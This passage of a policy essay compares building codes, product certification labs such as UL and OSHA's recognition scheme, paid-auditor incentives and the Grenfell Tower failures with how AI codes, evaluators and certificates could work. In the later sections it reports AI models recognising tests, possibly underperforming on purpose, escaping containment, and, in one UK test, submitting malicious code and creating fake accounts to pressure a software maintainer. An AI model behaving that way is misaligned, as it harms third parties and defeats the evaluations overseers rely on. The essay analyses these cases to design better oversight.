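On the other side, NFSA, which represents the sprinkler industry, counts one death per 1,421 fires in homes with working sprinklers and one per 104 in homes without. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between the homes, such as their age. A 2013 NFPA review estimated that the death rate was 82% lower with sprinklers, though sprinkler makers help to fund the NFPA. Owners rarely add sprinklers later because it costs much more, so a house built without them will usually still lack them when it is old.

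A legislature could reasonably have decided either way. Unlike a committee of fire experts, elected officials have special authority to say what a family should pay for safety. But the builders had around 50 chances to undo one defeat, and in South Carolina their win also delayed every unrelated improvement in the update. Developers that lost a vote on an expensive AI requirement would have the same incentive to turn to legislatures.

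A statute can stop local governments from weakening a code. Maryland does this for its home sprinkler rule, according to the Maryland State Fire Marshal's *Requirements for Automatic Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems in One- and Two-Family Dwellings* (2021). A federal AI law could likewise let states add requirements to a code but not remove any, although Congress could later repeal that protection.

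### Why the law names an edition

Governments usually adopt a private code through incorporation by reference. An agency issues a rule that identifies the code without reprinting it, and the code becomes binding as part of the rule (Bremer 2022, a teaching guide for law professors).

A federal agency that incorporates a private code by reference must state the code's title, date and edition, according to the current rules on eCFR. The approval covers only that edition, not later revisions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). Some state rules have similar wording. If the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) tightens a requirement the following year, the old text stays in force until the agency starts another rulemaking.

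This delay seems perverse for a safety code. An agency could avoid it by citing "the current edition", which lawyers call dynamic incorporation. But then the NFPA, a private organisation, could change the law at any meeting without a decision by any public official. People would also have to keep checking whether their legal duties had changed.

American courts are wary of letting private bodies make law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. State courts apply similar limits to building codes. In *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com* (1997), a plumbing officials' association argued that California had to adopt the 1991 mechanical code, which the association had helped publish, instead of another organisation's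 1994 version. The California Court of Appeal rejected the argument because accepting it would have given a private group a veto over state regulation.

Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, discusses several ways to update faster within these limits, including letting agencies determine that a newer standard is equivalent to the one in the rule.

Federal law on cribs and other products for infants offers a more promising model. When a standards body revises a standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has already adopted, it notifies the commission. The revision becomes the federal standard 180 days later, unless the commission decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety. An AI statute could copy this process with a shorter deadline. That would remove most of the three-year lag in adoption but would not speed up drafting.

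### Who owns a code that has become law

Standards bodies sell copies of their codes to help pay for writing them. That becomes awkward when people have to buy a copy to find out what the law requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) describes decades of inconsistent rulings on whether a code adopted into law stays under copyright. The Fifth Circuit held that model codes enter the public domain once they become law, siding with Peter Veeck, who had posted two Texas towns' building codes on his website. The Second and Ninth Circuits had earlier held that government use does not automatically end the copyright.

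In recent cases, courts have mostly avoided that question by relying on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, the standards body ASTM, the NFPA and another publisher sued a nonprofit that had posted their standards. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that it was fair use to post, for free and noncommercially, standards that governments had incorporated into law.

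The same reasoning has since helped UpCodes, a company that sells premium subscriptions to a building code library. UpCodes had posted ASTM standards cited in the International Building Code, which Philadelphia had adopted as law. On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit let the company keep the standards online (*American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.*, 2026).

The decision is provisional. As Gesmer and Updegrove (2026) point out in *IBR and Fair Use*, it only denied ASTM an order against UpCodes before trial, and the court had little evidence on how much of ASTM's income comes from standards that are also law. They support the Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress that would let a standards body keep its copyright if it let people read the text online for free. But they think the bill may not work as drafted, because a defendant could concede the copyright and still win on fair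 use.

This dispute matters less for an AI code, because sales would not pay for the drafting. Perhaps a few dozen companies would need a frontier AI code, compared with the hundreds of thousands of electricians who need the electrical code. The sponsor might as well publish the text for free from the start and find the money elsewhere.

### Where an AI code could attach

California's SB 53 already gives private codes a limited role. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require a developer to follow one. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it had considered a code and uses only parts of it.

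A developer must still follow its own published framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the framework says the developer complies with a particular edition of a code, the state can enforce that promise until the developer publishes a new framework. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their risk management while government bodies verify their claims. A code would at least give officials something more definite to verify. The baseline standards proposed in California's November recommendations could go further and cite a dated edition directly.

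The European Union offers more to a developer that complies. Article 40 of the AI Act gives a developer that follows a harmonised standard a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators presume it has met the legal duties the standard covers. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Until such a standard exists, developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance. Developers that follow neither must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Following the standard is therefore voluntary but by far the easiest course, and a public body, the Commission, decides which standards carry the presumption.

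In the United States, three proposals in Congress would create stronger hooks, though none was law as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They leave quite different places for a code:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator might borrow tests from a code, but developers would have no general duty to comply with it.
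- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is the closest match to a building permit, and the regulator could make compliance with a dated edition a condition of approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A code could help to show whether a developer had taken care, but strict liability would make that less relevant.

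A legislature could also reward compliance by reducing liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, proposed that governments authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would get a safe harbour protecting it from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

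A safe harbour doesn't require a ban on uncertified models, and it could attract developers quickly if they feared lawsuits. They would have little reason to join if courts rarely held them liable for misuse. The protection becomes more valuable to developers as courts hold them liable more often, but it also blocks more valid claims. That trade could still be worthwhile if the code were strict, but under a lax code the public would lose those claims without becoming safer. A legislature could reduce this risk by making compliance only a presumption of due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence that the developer knew of a danger the code had missed.

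### Can a private body keep a model off the market?

Many supporters of an industry-run AI regulator want it to enforce rules as well as write them. These supporters, who include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, usually take FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, as their model, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. FINRA can investigate, fine and expel its members, and expulsion may put a broker out of business. An AI equivalent could stop a company from selling a product that had cost it billions of dollars.

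Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate if they remain subordinate to public officials. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal telephone subsidy programme in which a private company estimates the money needed, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the decision. Horse racing is a closer parallel because a private authority drafts the rules. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down that arrangement because the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the rules. Congress quickly gave the commission the power to change them, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

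Supervision therefore does much to solve the delegation problem, but its timing matters. In an early ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that requiring prior review threatens the main reason for having a private regulator, because the private body becomes more like a slow government agency as more of its decisions need review beforehand.

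Zac Morgan of WLF argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, and that an AI version would be too, because FINRA's officials are not appointed in the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for people who exercise significant executive power. Supervision alone may not answer this objection. Courts have not accepted it so far, and FINRA still operates, but a new body with power over the largest AI companies would face the same challenge.

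Both objections are much weaker against the electrical code's arrangement. The NFPA leaves enforcement to public officials, so it can't fine an electrician or disconnect a house. The Cato essay recommends a similar division for AI. Private bodies would write standards and run tests, but any decision to suspend a model or exclude a developer would stay with an agency or take effect only after prompt agency review. The essay also suggests fixed deadlines for these reviews and provisional certificates for models with minor defects. A code body that accepted these limits would be fairly safe legally, but it would depend on an agency that acts promptly, and frontier developers currently have no such agency.

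### What replaces the building inspector

Buildings are easier to inspect because they stay in one place. An agency can inspect a model in a similar way if the developer runs it in American data centres. It can examine the test records, check the security of the machines and order the company to switch the model off. Forbidding cloud companies to host an uncertified model would be the equivalent of refusing a building an electricity connection.

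When a company serves its model from abroad, the agency can't enter the building. It has to work through businesses in its jurisdiction, such as app stores, payment companies and corporate customers. The EU generally requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the Union, whom regulators can question. If the developer refuses to cooperate and has no local assets, regulators can only cut off access, and determined users can often get around that.

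Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no authority can recall every copy. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own machines. Nearly all of a code's requirements for downloadable models would therefore have to apply before release. After release, an agency could still inspect the cloud companies and large businesses that run a model, but not people running it on a few computers at home, who are the main concern for some hazards.

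### How far insurers could enforce a code

Insurers can set conditions in many countries at once without new legislation, but their record with sprinklers suggests some caution about using them as substitutes. According to ProPublica, State Farm offered up to 10% off the premium for a house with sprinklers. On a premium of $1,500 a year, an owner with the full discount would need 30 years to recover the cost of a $4,500 system. The discount rewarded people who already wanted sprinklers but was far too small to replace the requirement that the states had removed.

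An insurer also has power only over those who need its policy. Mortgage lenders require homeowners to buy insurance, but the largest AI developers can absorb many losses themselves or go without cover. Congress could make insurance compulsory, as it did for nuclear power stations, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rules would give developers a stronger reason to buy it. Insurers would still have to price the risk without decades of claims data. They could also face many claims at once, because one defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers in the same week, whereas house fires are mostly independent of each other.

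Insurers could probably do more to enforce the code through the businesses that use AI. A hospital or a bank already buys liability cover, and its insurer could refuse to pay for damage caused by an uncertified model. This condition would apply to foreign and downloaded models too, because the policyholder is local even when the developer is not. It would mainly affect ordinary commercial harms, such as the leak of patients' records by a model.

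The policy limit caps an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst accidents. An insurer that owes at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that would prevent only the larger accident.

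## What certification laboratories do, and what they could test in AI

Fire insurers supported early product testing as well as the electrical code. William Henry Merrill, an engineer, inspected electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The next year he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 worth of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

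Merrill's first official report, in March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper that its maker advertised as fireproof and non-absorbent. He agreed that it was fireproof but failed it because it absorbed water and would not work as an insulator. According to UL's company history, *Engineering Progress* (2019), UL and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. UL had tested asbestos for fire and was right about its fire resistance, but its dust turned out to be deadly.

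In 1906 UL began licensing a label to manufacturers whose products passed its tests. In 1917 it separated its finances from the insurers and charged the manufacturers instead. They paid whether or not a product passed, and in those years about half failed.

### How a product gets its mark

A manufacturer that wants UL's mark on a wall socket applies, pays and sends samples. Engineers test the samples against a published standard. If the samples pass, UL lists the socket and writes a document for the factory that describes the approved construction, including its components and materials. When a factory is new to the scheme, an inspector must normally check the first production run before any marked products leave the building, according to *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers from UL Solutions, the company that now does UL's testing.

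After that, for most appliances, an engineer arrives at least four times a year, usually unannounced. The engineer compares the products on the line with the approved description, checks the test equipment and records, and sometimes sends samples back to the laboratory. UL can also take samples from shops. If a product doesn't match, the manufacturer must fix it, remove the mark or scrap it. The manufacturer can also ask UL to approve the change as an "alternate construction", and may keep shipping during the review at its own risk. A quarterly fee for the right to use the mark covers the inspections, according to UL Solutions' *UL Mark Certification Service FAQs*.

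FM Approvals, another large laboratory, used to schedule its audits with customers as a courtesy. It switched to unannounced audits for some products only because a 2019 federal directive required them (FM Approvals' *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020)).

### Who checks the laboratories

That directive came from OSHA, the workplace safety agency, whose rules once named UL and Factory Mutual as the laboratories that could approve certain equipment. A Baltimore laboratory called MET sued, and in 1983 OSHA settled by agreeing to keep working on a new rule. In 1984 OSHA conceded that its rules had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", as In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* recounts. MET sued again in 1987, and that December a judge gave the agency 120 days to finish the rule. OSHA then deleted the two names from 23 provisions, as it announced in the Federal Register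 (1988). MET won recognition in May 1989, according to OSHA (2002), about six years after the settlement.

Any laboratory in the world can now apply for OSHA recognition. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* lists what an applicant must show: the ability to test to particular standards, follow-up inspections of factories, a procedure for complaints, and complete independence from the makers, sellers and users of the products. OSHA staff generally visit the laboratory, and the agency publishes its preliminary finding for 30 days of public comment. Recognition covers only named standards and sites. The laboratory must apply to renew its recognition every five years, and OSHA audits the laboratory in the meantime.

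Employers must by law use approved equipment for 39 types of product. OSHA has no power over the manufacturers, but they seek certification because their customers need it. A government that could not yet agree to regulate AI developers could start the same way, by requiring its own agencies to buy only certified models.

### When a listed product proves dangerous

Sometimes the laboratory only has to warn people. In December 2025, UL Solutions (2025) announced that a manufacturer had mislabelled some children's life jackets that carried the UL mark. The jackets were certified for children under 50 pounds, but their labels also gave a range of 50 to 90 pounds, so a heavier child might not have floated properly.

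A laboratory can withdraw its mark from a product but cannot force a recall. In October 1998 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and the manufacturer announced a recall of about 8.4 million Omega fire sprinklers, which UL had listed. The commission alleged that 30–40% of the sprinklers removed from buildings for testing had failed to activate (CPSC 1998). The settlement also required the manufacturer to ask UL to withdraw its listing. UL then reopened its sprinkler standard, according to *"Almost" is not good enough for sprinklers*, an angry opinion piece in Fire Engineering.

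By then the company had been making Omegas for 16 years. The figures that supported the recall came from sprinklers taken out of ceilings, so an AI scheme would also need someone to keep testing models in use.

### When the tested firm pays

Charging the same fee for a pass or a failure removes the most obvious incentive to pass a bad product. But manufacturers can get quotes from several laboratories, and one with a reputation for strictness may lose business to an easier rival. UL's testing company has also had to satisfy shareholders since it listed on the stock exchange in 2024. OSHA's audits and the value of a trusted mark give laboratories reasons to be strict. It is hard to say how these pressures balance out for sockets, but a field experiment in India measured how similar pressures affect pollution audits.

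Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution board. The scheme had good safeguards on paper, including recertification of audit teams every two years and a ban on any firm auditing the same plant for more than three years running, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Doing the work properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

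Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the pollution board changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
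- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At plants that still chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

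Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from better auditors moving to the reformed plants.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. About a tenth of the plants had their utilities disconnected at least once in the year before the experiment.

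Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Still, some of the same firms became much more honest when their income no longer depended on the client, and that probably isn't unique to Gujarat.

An AI code could adopt all of these measures. A public body would randomly assign the evaluator, developers would pay into a common fund, and a second evaluator would repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would offer less protection in an industry with so few developers, since each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same companies again. The auditors under the September accord also lack the backing of a regulator that can cut off a company's electricity.

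The back-checks are harder to apply to frontier models, because two honest laboratories can get quite different numbers from the same model. Two honest people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, so a large gap points to carelessness or fraud.

### What would the certificate describe?

UL certifies a particular construction, and a laboratory could describe an AI model just as specifically. It could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would reveal any change to them. The description would also have to include the standing instructions the developer adds to each conversation, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the tools the model can use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier system's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the other systems it interacts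 with.

A developer can change the instructions and filters at any time, and its customers add their own tools. The rules would need to specify which changes cancel a certificate, because no developer could keep one for long if every change did, and if none did, the certificate would soon describe a version no longer in use.

UL's rule on alternate constructions suggests a compromise. The certificate could list the changes that need a new test, such as new weights or weaker filters against biological misuse, and the developer could make other changes without retesting if it keeps a record. Copying the rule that lets manufacturers ship during a review would be a mistake, at least for downloadable weights.

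Surprise inspections of a public model would be easier than factory visits. A laboratory could open an ordinary customer account, repeat some of the certification tests at any hour and compare the results. That would not work for models that a developer uses only internally. OSHA lets the makers of custom equipment judge its safety from their own test data, provided the employer keeps the data for inspection. A similar exception for internal models would have let OpenAI judge for itself the safety of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

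Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring rather than a snapshot of the model, because a model can change between one measurement and the next. That makes sense, but a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. UL checks a factory's procedures as well as its product, and a laboratory certifying AI would probably need to do both.

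### Access and competence

A manufacturer that wants the UL mark must give the field engineer immediate access to the factory. AI developers decide whether to give evaluators access. They grant it one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so an evaluator that displeases a developer may not get to test that developer's next model.

The tests an evaluator can run also depend on its access to the model. An evaluator using the public service tests the model and its filters together. To find out what the model could do if someone got past the filters, the evaluator needs a version without them. An evaluator investigating whether training taught the model to behave differently in tests would also want the training records, and perhaps the weights.

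*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that several companies offered more in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside teams with "employee-like access". OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which at that point would have required developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk wanted the leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release.

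Musk's testers would be competent, but they would be judging their competitors' products, and the boiler case shows how a company can use that position. Embedded evaluators seem better, provided the developer can't choose or dismiss them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Among other things, she wants companies to be required to fix the problems testers find. UL's inspectors can already insist on fixes, because a manufacturer cannot put the UL mark on a product that fails.

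It is less clear who could do the testing. Nguyen and colleagues write that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. They suggest pairing organisations with different strengths, such as RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so it would need very good security.

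OSHA recognises laboratories for named standards. The same practice in AI would help because a laboratory could qualify to test models' hacking skills without knowing any biology. But OSHA recognises a laboratory against a test standard that already exists, and according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, most standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier models and address narrower systems.

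Experienced testers also make mistakes, as Irregular did at Anthropic and Meta. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, accidentally gave two OpenAI models extra starting access in a hacking test. It disclosed the error in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). An AI code should probably require a second team to check the setup before a test begins.

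### How much a test score means

A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

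Suppose a similar gap appeared on a test of a dangerous skill, and a code required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%. Two laboratories could test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it needed the safeguards. The higher score is the better guide to danger, because attackers will adapt their setup too. A code would therefore have to specify how hard a laboratory must try to get the best performance out of a model. The developer usually knows most about how to do that, but it would benefit from withholding what it knows.

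Tests also stop being useful quickly. Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, and eight months later Astra got a perfect score. The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking on simulated company networks. A model first beat its small, weakly defended network in April 2026. By December, both Astra models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. That result is a clear warning about the two models, but a test on which they always succeed can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. If an AI code were revised as slowly as the electrical code, any particular hacking test it named would probably be obsolete.

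Nguyen and colleagues add that evaluators often do not report the uncertainty in their results. A model may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so a certificate based on a single run could be due to luck.

The most awkward problem is that a model, unlike a socket, may behave differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026, during a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test.

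The newer models may have attacked less often because they are better behaved or because they recognised the test. The lower attack rate alone does not show which. The replay did provide evidence against one excuse for Mythos 5, that it thought the target was part of a game, because telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

A model that recognises a capability test could also deliberately score badly. Examining the model's internal activity might eventually expose this. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate such activity into text, but Jack Lindsey, writing for its interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

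### What a laboratory could certify now

Some useful claims about a developer do not depend on these uncertain scores. For example, a laboratory can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet, much as an inspector checks a socket. The table is a rough judgement of what a laboratory could certify in late 2026.

| Claim | How a laboratory would check it | Certifiable now? |
|---|---|---|
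| Test machines cannot reach the internet | Inspect the network and try to connect out | Yes |
| Only a few named people can copy the weights | Review access rights and logs, and attempt a theft | Yes, for a specified kind of attacker |
| The developer ran the evaluations its safety framework promises | Compare the records with the framework and repeat a sample | Yes |
| Filters block requests for dangerous instructions | Pay specialists to try to get past them | Partly, and not for long |
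| The model cannot help a novice make a pathogen | Have biologists test it without filters | Only if the model is clearly incapable |
| The model has no hidden dangerous capability | No accepted test | No |
| The model will not act against its developer when it expects no one to notice | No accepted test | No |

Burglar-resistant safes offer a useful precedent for testing a model's filters. UL rates a safe by how many minutes it holds out against skilled testers with specified tools. A laboratory could likewise certify that ten specialists using known methods failed to get past a model's filters in 200 hours. The certificate would need an early expiry date, because people keep finding new methods.

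The fifth row becomes harder to certify as models improve. A poor score from a weak model is fairly convincing because it is consistent with the model's other results. The same score from a model that does excellent work in related fields might mean the laboratory used a poor setup or the model deliberately underperformed.

A certificate for the first three rows would still be worth having, because it would cover the mistake that let Meta's model out and the public could learn from it whether a company had kept its own promises. Buyers could take it as proof that the model is safe, so the mark should list the hazards that the laboratory tested for. Nguyen and colleagues want any new body to state plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

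### An argument instead of a checklist

Where no accepted test exists, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their frameworks.

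Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model will not lead to a new kind of cyberattack. It might argue that the model lacks the skill, that filters would stop most attempts anyway, and that staff could shut down a misused account within minutes. It would offer separate evidence for each point, and a reviewer could challenge each point, for example by asking whether the model might have recognised that its skills were being tested. The main advantage of this approach over a checklist is that an imperfect test can provide some evidence without having to settle the whole question.

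Feakins and colleagues support the method but think AI researchers have left out much of what makes it work. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and rely on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would then cover decisions such as whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

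Other critics are more doubtful about safety cases as a method. Feakins and colleagues discuss one objection from AI safety research, that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", their term for a long document that rubber-stamps a decision. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one convincing argument and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British military practice behind this criticism requires reassessment for as long as the equipment is in use.

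The worry about paper safety seems the most serious, because a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants to conclude that it is safe. Outsiders could counter this by writing a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. But an outsider with full access and a motive to find flaws would at least make those flaws harder for the developer to ignore.

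Someone also has to decide whether the developer's argument is good enough. That is harder than failing a socket on a measurement, because a developer whose argument is rejected can always produce another. The reviewer would need to understand the model nearly as well as the developer does and have the power to reject the argument.

Feakins and colleagues oppose a proposal to turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, because the method depends on fitting the argument to the system. A code could instead list objections that every safety case must answer, such as the possibility that the model recognised that it was being tested. Anyone could propose an addition, and a committee could adopt it without waiting for someone to invent a new test.

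## Cases in which codes and certificates failed

An objection gets onto such a list only if somebody raises it and a committee acts on it. People raised the right objections with the British government for more than 17 years before the fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London.

### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London began in a fourth-floor kitchen on June 14, 2017. Once it reached the outside wall, it climbed to the roof in less than half an hour. It killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the tower in panels with a polyethylene core between two thin aluminium sheets. Polyethylene is a plastic that burns fiercely, and the foam insulation behind the panels was also combustible.

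English law required outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately and left the details to Approved Document B, which the government wrote itself. For tall buildings, this guidance accepted panels with a "Class 0" surface, a grade based on small-scale laboratory tests of how flames spread across a material. The tests did not measure whether the material behind the surface would burn, so a panel with a highly combustible core could pass. Because the government wrote the guidance, the Grenfell Tower fire is better evidence about certification and slow revision than about open committees.

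According to the final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (September 2024), the government department responsible had plenty of evidence that this was the wrong test. In December 1999 a parliamentary committee warned that it should not take a deadly fire to make the government act on cladding. In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, burned a large test wall clad in aluminium panels with polyethylene cores. The panels performed very badly, but BRE's report did not spell out the danger. The department did not publish the result or check how many buildings had such panels.

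Officials did amend the guidance in 2006, but they added the word "filler" to a paragraph on insulation late in the process and without proper consultation. Builders could not agree on what the word covered. The electrical code's rule against introducing new ideas after the first draft would probably have kept the word out until people could comment on it.

In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, killed six people. In January 2013 Brian Martin, the official in charge of Approved Document B, told a colleague that it took two or three readings to work out what the document meant. A few weeks later he told the inquest into the fire that it needed no revision, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. That March the coroner wrote to the government that it was "a most difficult document to use" and asked for clear guidance on outside walls. The department planned a new edition for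 2016 or 2017.

The new edition never appeared. Since 2011, ministers had followed a rule that any new regulation must be offset by a cut elsewhere, and by 2016 by three. Officials assumed that even a clarification would count as an addition, because builders would have to spend time reading it. The team had also shrunk from 14 construction professionals in 2006 to five technical specialists in 2015. The research meant to support the revision arrived in February 2015, but the department did not publish it until 2019, and none of it dealt with outside walls.

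Between March 2014 and April 2017, a cross-party group in Parliament wrote to the department at least 14 times about the guidance. Its letters warned specifically about Class 0 and combustible materials. Martin wrote to a colleague that the group's secretary was "very annoying" and that the department would change the guidance "when we're ready". The department's top civil servant from 2015 had never heard of Lakanal House.

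This is good evidence for an open amendment cycle. Under the NFPA's rules, one overworked official could not have put the matter off for years, because a committee would have had to answer the group's proposal publicly and the group could have challenged a refusal.

But an ordinary cycle that began with the coroner's letter would probably have been too late for Grenfell. The electrical code recently took at least two years to go from the last proposal to publication, so new text would have appeared in spring 2015 at the earliest. By then the refurbishment was under way, and new editions rarely apply to work that officials have already approved. A cycle would have had to take up the problem after the 2001 test, but outsiders could not cite the result because the department had not published it.

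### How the materials got their certificates

Manufacturers also hid bad results. A builder could use combustible insulation on a tall building if a complete wall containing it passed a large fire test. Celotex, which made most of Grenfell's insulation, failed this test at BRE in February 2014. It passed in May with a wall that contained extra fire-resistant boards, which the test report did not mention. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the manager of BRE's test hall knew about the boards and had advised Celotex how to improve its wall. BRE had never trained him in what independence required.

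In a 2007 test, K15 insulation made by Kingspan, a rival manufacturer, kept burning after the test flame was out. BRE told Kingspan this privately but wrote in its report only that the wall as a whole had not met the criteria, which was the wording Kingspan wanted.

Certification bodies then made the claims stronger. The British Board of Agrément stated in 2008 that K15 was Class 0, although no test data supported this, and let Kingspan dictate what the certificate said about fire. It also certified the aluminium panels as having a Class 0 surface without any evidence that the polyethylene version had passed the required test, which was itself the wrong one for the guidance to rely on.

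When a wall passed the large fire test, the result applied only to that combination of panels, insulation and fixings. Staff at Local Authority Building Control, which issued certificates to help products get quick approval from inspectors, mistakenly thought a pass meant that a product in the wall was suitable for tall buildings in general.

The inquiry blamed much of this on the certifiers' wish to please paying customers. The manufacturers were dishonest, but the inquiry concluded that rigorous procedures at the Board of Agrément would have stopped them. BRE faced similar pressures after the government privatised it in 1997. The government also lost a source of frank advice, because the department told BRE to provide only the services in its contracts and not to volunteer opinions on policy.

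A national body, UKAS, was supposed to check the certifiers and laboratories. It watched only one of BRE's large fire tests between 2008 and 2016. Its strongest sanction was to withdraw accreditation, which was voluntary. In 2021, BRE complained about a UKAS assessor's report that criticised its record-keeping and internal audits, and UKAS withdrew the report without telling the assessor. American laboratories have more to lose if OSHA withdraws its recognition, because the law requires employers to use approved versions of many kinds of equipment.

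The government changed the regulations and guidance on outside walls after the fire, but the wider reforms are slow. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the recommendations on revising Approved Document B. A single construction regulator, which the inquiry wanted to issue the certificates itself, would follow in 2028 or 2029. Both the regulator and a duty on manufacturers to give it a product's full testing history need new legislation. The government says it has completed one of the reforms, a public record of what coroners and inquiries recommend and what ministers do about it. The department had no such record in 2013, which is partly why it lost track of its promise to the coroner.

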